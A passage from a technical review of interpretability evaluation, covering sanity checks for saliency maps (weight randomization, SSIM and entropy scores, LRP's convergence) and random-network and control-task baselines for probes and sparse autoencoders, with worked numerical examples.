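Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, began with MNIST's images of single digits. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, because the rest of the image is blank, so even an accurate method could produce similar maps for both. They suspected a milder version of this problem in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centered object that matches the label.

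They expressed the objection in causal terms. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights learned on task t, θ′ for random weights and E for the saliency method. The effect of the network on the map of image x is then an average over the tasks that the image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(E(x,\theta_t)-E(x,\theta')\big)\Pr(t\mid x)$$

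Yona and Greenfeld called the result from Adebayo's group confounded because the group had looked only at natural tasks. "Confounded" is arguably too strong, since replacing the weights directly while keeping the image fixed removes the usual source of confounding. The formula supports the simpler point that two maps that agree on one task may differ on another, and that a method ignores the network only if its two maps agree on every task.

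Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which they knew which part of the image determined the label. In one, a network learned to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. Its Guided Backpropagation maps of whole digits differed clearly from those of a random network. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image. They trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify what had been added, if anything, both to 99 percent accuracy. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

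They also built a task from pairs of small ImageNet pictures. One picture in each pair came from a group of five categories that included espresso and banana, and the other came from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the category of the first group's picture, and the position of the two pictures was random. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs until it was right about 77 percent of the time. For a pair with an espresso and a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, or with the ResNet18 before fine-tuning, the methods highlighted both pictures.

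These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation shows nothing a network has learned. They do not show that it reflects the upper layers, because the random network differs from the trained one in every layer. A network that learns to find circles can develop early filters that respond to circles, and Nie and colleagues had already shown that Guided Backpropagation depends on early filters. Randomizing only the upper layers of the circle network would have shown whether the difference in the maps came from those layers or from the early filters. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more generally that the test may be too weak to distinguish existing methods, since both methods pass on a suitable task.

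The kind of data matters too. The 2018 paper had blamed the poor showing of Integrated Gradients on its multiplication by the image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect by leaving out that step:

$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

Leaving out the multiplication gives (1, 5) instead of (2, 5) for the hand-worked network $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at (2, 1), with a zero baseline. The group randomized an Inception network from the top down. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third layer on, while the usual maps kept the image's structure. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps before and after randomization was also almost half as high. But the entries no longer add up to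 the difference in scores. In the hand-worked network, they add up to 6, while the difference is 7.

The group then ran the cascade on BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it to classify sentences as positive or negative. BERT represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, and the group added up the attributions within each list to get one score per word. Both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the top layer was randomized, and the typical similarity to the original scores was close to zero. Unlike photographs, the lists have no outlines that could show through in the attributions, and positive and negative entries cancel in the sum. The failure of Integrated Gradients on photographs therefore does not carry over to text.

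A method's result can also depend on the network's architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They awarded points by eye for how much the maps changed on 15 detections. All four methods got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients got 5 and both versions of Guided Backpropagation got 1.

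The 7 points for Guided Backpropagation are easy to misread because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, which makes the method the same as the plain gradient there. The low score on Faster R-CNN also partly reflects a checkerboard pattern in the random network's maps. The study is small, and its account of Faster R-CNN is inconsistent. In the text, every method passes on every detector, but captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing.

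### What random upper layers leave intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from two tests that gave conflicting results. Several of these researchers had helped invent Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), one of the methods that do poorly under randomization. LRP starts with the class score and passes it back layer by layer to the pixels, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

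The group blurred the 30 regions that a map ranked highest in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one after another, and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better on this occlusion test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But Guided Backpropagation did worse than those three methods in the randomization cascade, scored by SSIM.

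Part of the disagreement comes from SSIM itself. For a small window of two maps A and B, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the pixel values, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Binder's group proved that, as long as the covariance is not negative, no map scores better than an unrelated one, so a program that outputs pure noise gets an almost perfect result.

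A simple model shows what this does to a comparison of methods. Suppose that randomization leaves a structure with variance s in a method's maps, and that each map also has its own independent noise with variance n. The covariance is then s and each variance is s + n, so without the small constant the factor is

$$\frac{2s}{2(s+n)}=\frac{s}{s+n}$$

Without noise, the factor is 1 and the method fails. With noise as strong as the structure, the factor is 0.5 and the method looks much better, even though the structure still does not depend on the weights. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so this effect may explain part of the plain gradient's good result.

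The group also argues from the structure of the partly random network, g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the random layers above them. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it whatever g is, so an accurate map leaves that pixel dark before and after randomization. In one experiment, the group kept the trained weights of a VGG-16 network up to layer 12 and randomized the rest five times. The LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, and still marked the lake and the grass as unimportant.

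Regions with strong activations also tend to stay important. Compare $n_L$ large activations with $n_S$ small ones, where each large activation is K times as big as each small one, and weight all of them with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large ones contribute a positive amount in total, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is

$$P=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

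For K = 10 and equal numbers of small and large activations, this probability is about 3 percent, so a region that strongly excites the trained lower layers will usually also dominate the input to a random layer. The advantage shrinks when small activations are much more common. If there are a hundred times as many small activations as large ones, the probability rises to 25 percent.

Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections copy activations past a layer unchanged. When the group randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. If a network's output hardly changes, its saliency map should hardly change either, so a method that produces very different maps in that case is wrong.

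That argument is convincing for single layers of networks with skip connections but weaker for the full cascade, whose first phase already makes the predictions meaningless. Strong activations explain why a map keeps highlighting the same region, but not why it ignores the chosen class. Nie and colleagues had found that Guided Backpropagation maps for different classes hardly differ even when no layer is randomized, so what randomization leaves intact cannot explain that similarity.

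The occlusion test is also inconclusive because, like the older deletion tests, it can favor a procedure that outlines the main object without using the network. Binder's group acknowledged that occlusion is an imperfect criterion but wrote that top-down randomization seems unrelated to any use of a well-trained network. A reviewer checking the wolf classifier for reliance on snow would disagree, because that fault may lie in the upper layers.

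The group accepted the test's premise that a change in the weights should change the map, but recommended using the similarity score only to decide whether a map responds to randomization at all. On this view, a lower SSIM does not make one passing method better than another.

### Smoothed and entropy-based tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with two new versions. The first deals with noise by applying SmoothGrad's averaging before and after some layers are randomized, and then comparing the two averaged maps:

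$$q=\rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+g_i,\theta),\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+g_i,\theta'_l)\right)$$

Here ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM, $g_i$ is the noise added to copy i, and $\theta'_l$ denotes the weights after randomization has reached layer l. The group randomized the layers from the bottom up so that trained lower layers could not pass strong activations to randomized layers above them. They recommended N = 50 because results changed little at larger N.

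In the simple model above, averaging reduces the noise from n to n/N. With s = n and N = 50, the similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and the structure that survived randomization becomes visible. Real maps changed much less. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging strongly raised the similarity scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad but hardly changed those of Guided Backpropagation and LRP. The largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

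The second version drops the similarity measure. It sorts a map's values into B bins, calculates the share $p_i$ of values in each bin, and measures how evenly they are spread with the entropy ξ. It then compares the trained network's map e with the map e′ of a completely random network:

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i,\qquad q=\frac{\xi(e')-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

For example, if 90 percent of a map's values fall in one bin and 10 percent in another, the entropy is 0.325. If randomization spreads the values evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.693, and the score is 1.13. A higher score is considered better because a random network's output is less certain and its explanation should be less orderly.

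The entropy test changed the ranking of ten methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Guided Backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, though no method was best throughout. Hedström and colleagues also included a control that the 2018 rankings had lacked, a "method" that outputs random values. It ranked lower with the entropy test than with the original one, as it should, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below it by small margins.

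Guided Backpropagation's higher ranking does less to vindicate the method than it seems. Nie and colleagues had found that its map keeps more of the background in a random network than in a trained one, which would tend to spread the values over more bins and raise the entropy. Its score therefore probably reflects its dependence on the early filters, which nobody disputed. The plain gradient is at a disadvantage because its maps are already noisy for the trained network, which leaves little room for the entropy to rise.

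The entropy also does not depend on where the values are. If randomization moved a bright patch from a truck to a cloud without changing its brightness, the entropy would stay the same and the score would be zero, even though the explanation had changed completely.

The group compared the tests by disturbing the images or the weights, first slightly and then severely. A reliable test should give stable results after a slight disturbance and different results after a severe one, and the group combined these two requirements into a score from 0 to 1. Over 16 combinations of data, network and set of methods, the entropy test scored highest nine times, the smoothed test seven times and the original test never. The margins were often small, and the best score was 0.74. The group concluded that every method it tried responds to randomization to some degree and so passes the yes-or-no check that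 Binder's group had recommended. This conclusion, too, applies to the network as a whole and not to its upper layers.

### Rules that lose the upper layers

A proof published before most of these criticisms explains why some methods cannot reflect the upper layers, whatever the task or the similarity measure. *When Explanations Lie* examines a version of LRP called the z⁺ rule, which keeps only positive contributions. Write $a_i$ for the activation of unit i in one layer, $w_{ij}$ for the weight that connects it to unit j in the next, and $R_j$ for the relevance that has arrived at unit j. The rule is

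$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{\max(a_iw_{ij},0)}{\sum_k\max(a_kw_{kj},0)}\,R_j$$

Each step multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Such matrices pull different starting points toward each other. Take a network with two units in every layer, and suppose each step applies the same matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The table follows the relevance for two classes. At the top, one class depends only on the first unit and the other only on the second.

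| Steps toward the pixels | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 5 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.66, 0.34) |

After five steps the two classes have almost the same map. In general, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix $c\,\gamma^T$, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Applied to any relevance R at the top, it gives $c\,(\gamma^TR)$. The vector c determines the map's pattern, and the upper layers affect only its scale, $\gamma^TR$. Rescaling the map for display removes that factor.

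This convergence occurs in the trained network, so it does not depend on how anyone randomizes weights or compares maps. The proof applies to the z⁺ rule, which Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation also use. It does not cover Guided Backpropagation, which multiplies by weights of both signs and loses information about the class for the reason Nie and colleagues gave. Only experiments can show how close the product comes to rank 1 in real networks of limited depth.

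The two explanations have more in common than this suggests. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, observed that Guided Backpropagation, the z⁺ rule and a related method, RectGrad, all discard some negative terms on the way down. What remains comes mostly from weights that point in roughly the same direction as the input. They measured the result by the cosine of the angle between the map R and the image x:

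$$\alpha(R,x)=\frac{\langle R,x\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

In the hand-worked network, for the input (2, 1), the plain gradient (1, 5) has an alignment of 0.61 with the input, and the Guided Backpropagation map (3, 3) has 0.95. The three authors proved that for a network with one random hidden layer and enough filters, any method in this family approximately returns the image. Nie and colleagues had already proved this for Guided Backpropagation with normally distributed weights, but the newer theorem requires only that the random weights have no preferred direction.

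Zheng and colleagues regard this as a defense. In their view, such a map shows the information from the image that the network uses, and critics were wrong to read it as a score for each pixel. This reasonably describes what trained filters let through, but "uses" is too strong, because their own theorem implies that the map of a random network shows nearly the whole image. Which of the information passing the filters counts toward a particular class depends on the upper layers, which the map leaves out.

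### Whether the maps help people find faults

A method can pass every randomization test and still be of no use to a reviewer. Testing whether it is useful requires networks with known faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and three co-authors built such faults into image classifiers. Saliency maps revealed that a classifier relied on the background, but they did not reliably identify mislabeled training images. People asked to judge whether a classifier was defective relied mainly on its predictions and failed to recognize bad classifiers from the maps.

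The researchers in the background experiment knew what they were looking for, but a reviewer usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the reviewer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks that verifiably relied on an artifact added to the images, and compared them with networks that did not. When the user did not know about the artifact, the methods were ineffective at detecting reliance on it, especially if it was hard to see, like a slight blur of the background. Saliency maps also suggested reliance on an artifact in networks that did not use it. The study could identify these false alarms only because it included clean networks as a control.

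Saliency maps can be tested on medical images because doctors can mark where a disease is. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) applied eight saliency methods to chest X-rays and measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect maps. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline the disease. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained to locate it. Five of the eight methods failed the weight randomization test on the pneumothorax images, but only two failed it on the pneumonia images, which supports Yona and Greenfeld's point that the test's result depends on the task.

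Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They compared seven methods with human experts at locating ten conditions. GradCAM, which had passed in 2018, was generally the best of the seven, but all of them were significantly worse than the experts. The gap was widest for conditions that were small or had complicated shapes, where a doctor would most need help. Poor localization can also come from the classifier. If it recognizes a disease from something elsewhere in the image, an accurate map will highlight that area instead of the disease.

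In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that, for reasonably flexible classes of networks, any method that satisfies completeness and is linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves near an input. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients has both properties.

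Two networks with a single input show why this is possible:

$$f_1(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad f_2(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Both networks give 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so with a baseline of 0, every complete method assigns x = 2 an attribution of 2 in each. But a slight increase in x raises the first network's score and lowers the second's. The attribution can't distinguish these cases, whereas evaluating each network at x = 2.1 can. The group recommended defining the question first and then, where possible, querying the network directly. The theorem proves that these methods can fail, not that they fail on every network. The signed values of Integrated Gradients do respond to randomized weights, so passing a sanity check does not rule out this kind of failure.

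### What became of the methods that failed

Researchers kept using Guided Backpropagation. Padmanabhan and colleagues made it one of their two basic methods for explaining object detectors in 2023, and Hedström's group included it in their comparison in 2024. A 2024 review by Wang and colleagues describes it alongside GradCAM and the plain gradient. These papers are all about explanation methods, so they give little evidence of how often engineers or doctors use it.

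The tests became standard. Hedström and colleagues described the weight randomization test as widely used and added their versions to Quantus, a public software library for evaluating explanations. The 2018 verdicts also spread into the general literature, usually without the later qualifications. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed, but adds that the metrics and the visual impression sometimes disagreed.

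By 2026, Guided Backpropagation had become a standard example of sanity-check failure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for authors, traces common failures to choices that papers leave unstated. It pairs modified backpropagation rules with sanity-check failure and gives Guided Backpropagation as the example. It attributes such failures to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Adebayo and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2018, when they rejected failing methods only for particular tasks.

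Changes in architecture may do more than any test to end the use of Guided Backpropagation. Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications, usually use a smooth function in place of ReLU. Guided Backpropagation changes only how gradients pass through ReLU, so without ReLU it reduces to the plain gradient, as it does in EfficientDet-D0. Transformers also create a new problem for saliency maps. They cut an image into patches and mix information between the patches in every layer, so a patch in the upper layers no longer represents only its own part of the image.

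Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, responded by changing the network instead of the method. In their Hindered Transformer, the patches do not exchange information, and a separate summary unit collects a contribution from each. The score for class c is then a sum over the patches p,

$$S_c=\sum_p w_c\cdot v_p$$

where $v_p$ is the total contribution of patch p and $w_c$ contains the weights of the class-score layer. The saliency map displays the terms of this sum. The authors accept some loss of accuracy in return. The separation is not complete, because the network decides how much attention to give a patch by comparing it with the others, so changing one patch can alter the contribution of another.

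To score the maps, Jeanneret and colleagues added patches to a blank or blurred image in order of importance and recorded how quickly the class probability rose. They also removed patches in the same order and recorded how quickly it fell. Like the deletion tests from before 2018, this compares a map with the trained network's behavior and uses no null model. Unlike Guided Backpropagation, the design guarantees that the map depends on $w_c$, since new values for $w_c$ change every term of the sum. But patches with large contributions $v_p$ will tend to stand out even when $w_c$ is random, so a map from this network could still resemble the original after the top layer is randomized.

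## Random controls for probes and for the first sparse autoencoders, 2018 to 2024

In 2018, the year of the saliency-map sanity checks, researchers also began comparing trained language models with random ones, at first to test probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. From 2023 they used the same comparison to test sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that people can try to name. In both cases, the random networks preserved a lot of information about which words were in the text. A high score was therefore weak evidence of what a model had learned in training if the method could reach that score from the words alone.

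### Probes and untrained encoders

A language model turns each word of a text into a list of numbers and passes these through its layers, so every word has its own activations in every layer. To find out whether the activations represent parts of speech, for example, a researcher takes sentences with a label on every word, runs them through the model, and trains a probe to predict the labels. The simplest probe is linear. For a word with activations h, it computes

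$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

Softmax turns the scores for the possible labels into probabilities. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, A and b, and leaves the language model unchanged. Because the probe learns from thousands of labeled examples, its success on new sentences may come mostly from that training rather than from grammar the language model has learned.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word. They trained some to translate, some to predict the next word and some on other tasks, and left others with random weights. The probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either 45 parts of speech or 1,327 supertags, finer categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbors. As a baseline, Zhang and Bowman gave each word its most frequent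 label in the probe's training data. The table below shows the percentage of correct labels for the best layer of each network.

| Probe's training data | Label | Lookup table | Random LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Part of speech | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| All | Supertag | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 1 percent | Part of speech | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| 1 percent | Supertag | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

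With all the data, the best trained network beat the lookup table by 7.1 points on parts of speech, and the random network beat it by 3.9. The random network therefore achieved more than half of the apparent gain without any training. On supertags, it achieved almost two thirds.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random LSTM mixes each word with its neighbors in a way a probe can undo. With enough examples, the probe can then memorize which combinations of words go with which label. They tested this by training probes to name a nearby word from the activations, and the random networks beat all the trained ones. Memorizing combinations takes many examples, which explains why the random network fell below the lookup table when the probe had only 1 percent of the data. The trained networks lost much less accuracy, so they had learned something about grammar that the random network lacked.

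Belinkov and colleagues found that the first layer of translation models was better than the second for predicting parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman saw the same pattern in random networks, where the first layer reached 93.8 percent and the second 90.3. The difference may therefore come from the architecture rather than from learning to translate.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A random encoder shows what a probe can do without a trained network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and replaced the labels instead. They drew a random part of speech for each distinct word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is

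$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe labeled 97.2 percent of words correctly on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe improved by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 on the control task, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

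A second pair of tasks gave a worse result. The real task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control task, each distinct word was randomly assigned to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and it kept that assignment in every sentence. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 percent on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

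Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, switches off random units during training. It did not reliably help, and for parts of speech it reduced the same probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better, keeping accuracy on the real task at 97.2 percent while lowering accuracy on the control to 80.6 percent.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from easier access to the identity of each word.

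These two controls resemble the two tests that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps. A random encoder is a form of weight randomization. A control task is closer to label randomization, except that only the probe learns the false labels and the network keeps its real training. The linear probe and the larger one also read the same activations, so low selectivity counts against a particular probe, not against the claim that the network represents the property.

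### Objections to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted the need for controls but objected to this construction. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in a control task it always has the same label. Memorization is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one, so subtracting one accuracy from the other compares two rather different problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure includes the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy, and it was meant to make the result depend less on the probe's settings.

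A more serious problem is that accuracy on a control task also depends on the activations, because those that make words easy to identify also make random labels easy to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe using prompts reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own ability. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this doubt, since the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2 percent on the control task with ELMo's first layer and 65.2 percent with its second.

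Researchers continued to use control tasks despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review for AI safety, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to check for one shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching a state from a language model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes outscored this control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

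Neither kind of control shows that the network uses the property. A probe may find real grammatical information that later layers ignore.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A probe can find only properties that somebody has thought to label, so researchers also wanted a method that would list what a network represents without labels. A network's neurons, the individual units in a layer, do not provide a clear list because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The neuron was in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

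A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few features are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns activations x into a longer list f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from f:

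$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_df+b_d$$

Each entry of f is the activation of one latent. The matching column of $W_d$, which has length 1, is that latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", but whether a latent matches anything the network represents is what needs testing. Training minimizes the average over many activations of

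$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' activations, which encourages most of them to be zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

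The encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the decoder returns (2, 0). Two neurons can therefore store three features without loss when only one is present at a time. But if the first two features are both present with strength 2, then x = (1, 1.73), the latents are (1, 1, 0), and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), which is half the right answer, so the method needs features that rarely occur together.

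The penalty also makes the value of each active latent slightly too low. For a single feature of strength 2, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2 instead of f = 2. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each input. With k = 32, at most 32 latents are active for any word, however large the dictionary.

### How researchers score sparse autoencoders

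Nobody has a list of the features a language model really represents, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1-\frac{\sum_x\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. If the three-feature example has one input for each feature alone and one for each pair, all with strength 2, the total variation is 24 and the total error is 3, so explained variance is 0.875. The formula also applies to a random network's activations, because it does not depend on whether they reflect learning.

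Loss recovered measures how well the network still works when the reconstruction replaces its real activations. Let H be the network's usual prediction loss, $H_*$ its loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ its loss with zeros in place of the activations. The measure is

$$\frac{H_*-H_0}{H-H_0}$$

If a network's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and 5.0 with the layer set to zero, the autoencoder recovers (3.4 − 5.0)/(3.0 − 5.0), or 80 percent, of the loss. Bricken and colleagues reported 79 percent for their main autoencoder, which had 4,096 latents. They warned that such percentages probably overstate how good the reconstruction is, because setting a whole layer to zero gives an especially poor baseline. The measure is also useless for a random network, which predicts badly with or without the reconstruction.

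The auto-interpretability score is the only one of these measures that concerns meaning. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short description. The score shows how well a language model can then predict the latent's activity from the description alone. It has three forms:

- In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model predicts how active the latent is on every token, meaning every word or piece of a word. The score is the correlation with the real activations. Bricken's group used Anthropic's model Claude, with 60 passages of nine tokens for each latent.
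- In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain an activating token.
- In fuzzing, the passages have marks around certain tokens, and the model decides whether the marks are on tokens that activate the latent.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing in 2024 as substitutes for simulation that require less compute, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). Their scores can differ. If a latent is active only on the word "bank" in financial news, the description "financial news" may score well in detection but poorly in fuzzing, because it does not say which word matters. All three methods give higher scores to latents that are easy to describe. A latent that is active only on the word "nature" can score nearly perfectly, even if the network has learned nothing.

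### A one-layer transformer with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues recognized that an autoencoder might find patterns in the text instead of in the network. As a control, they shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which had 512 neurons in the layer under study. This keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys what the network has learned. They trained an autoencoder on the shuffled network and scored its latents in the same ways as those from the trained network.

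Many of the shuffled network's latents were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a period. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the group could make little sense of them. Single-token latents are to be expected from a random network, because even with shuffled weights, every token enters the network as its own list of numbers, and an autoencoder can assign a latent to each common one. For the same reason, Zhang and Bowman's probes had done as well as the lookup table on random word vectors, before any LSTM layer.

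Heap and colleagues later summarized this control as showing that auto-interpretability scores distinguish well between random and trained one-layer transformers. But *Towards Monosemanticity* reports in its appendix that when Claude predicted activations from descriptions, the median score was higher for the shuffled network. It explains that the shuffled network's latents fell into two clusters. The shuffled network had more single-token latents than the trained network, and they were more strictly tied to their token, which made them trivial to predict. Among the remaining latents, the trained network scored higher, and the shuffled network did about as well as ordinary neurons.

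The median can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose single-token latents score 0.8 in both networks, while other latents score 0.5 in the trained network and 0.1 in the random one. If 20 percent of the trained network's latents are single-token and 60 percent of the random network's are, the medians are 0.5 and 0.8. The random network has the higher median even though its single-token latents score the same as the trained network's and its other latents score lower.

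Two other scores did favor the trained network. For one, a member of the group rated latents by hand, without knowing their origin, on a scale up to 14. The median was 12 for the trained network's latents and 0 for its neurons. The shuffled network's latents scored lower than the trained network's, but up to 3 of the 14 points were for sensible effects on the output, which a shuffled network cannot have.

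The other score measured only those effects. Claude read a latent's description and predicted which tokens the latent would make more likely to come next. Its median accuracy was 74 percent for the trained network's latents, 53 percent for neurons, and 50 percent (chance) for the shuffled network's latents. The group valued this test because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, so any sensible effects a latent has on later predictions must come from the network. For example, when the group removed a latent that responded to Arabic script, the network became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

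This is good evidence that the trained network uses its latents, but it does not show that they are abstract. A latent active only on the word "New" could pass by making "York" more likely. The group also found a matching Arabic latent in a second transformer trained from a different random start, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two latents' activations. Both networks learned from the same texts, so the match could come from those texts.

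### Board games and proteins

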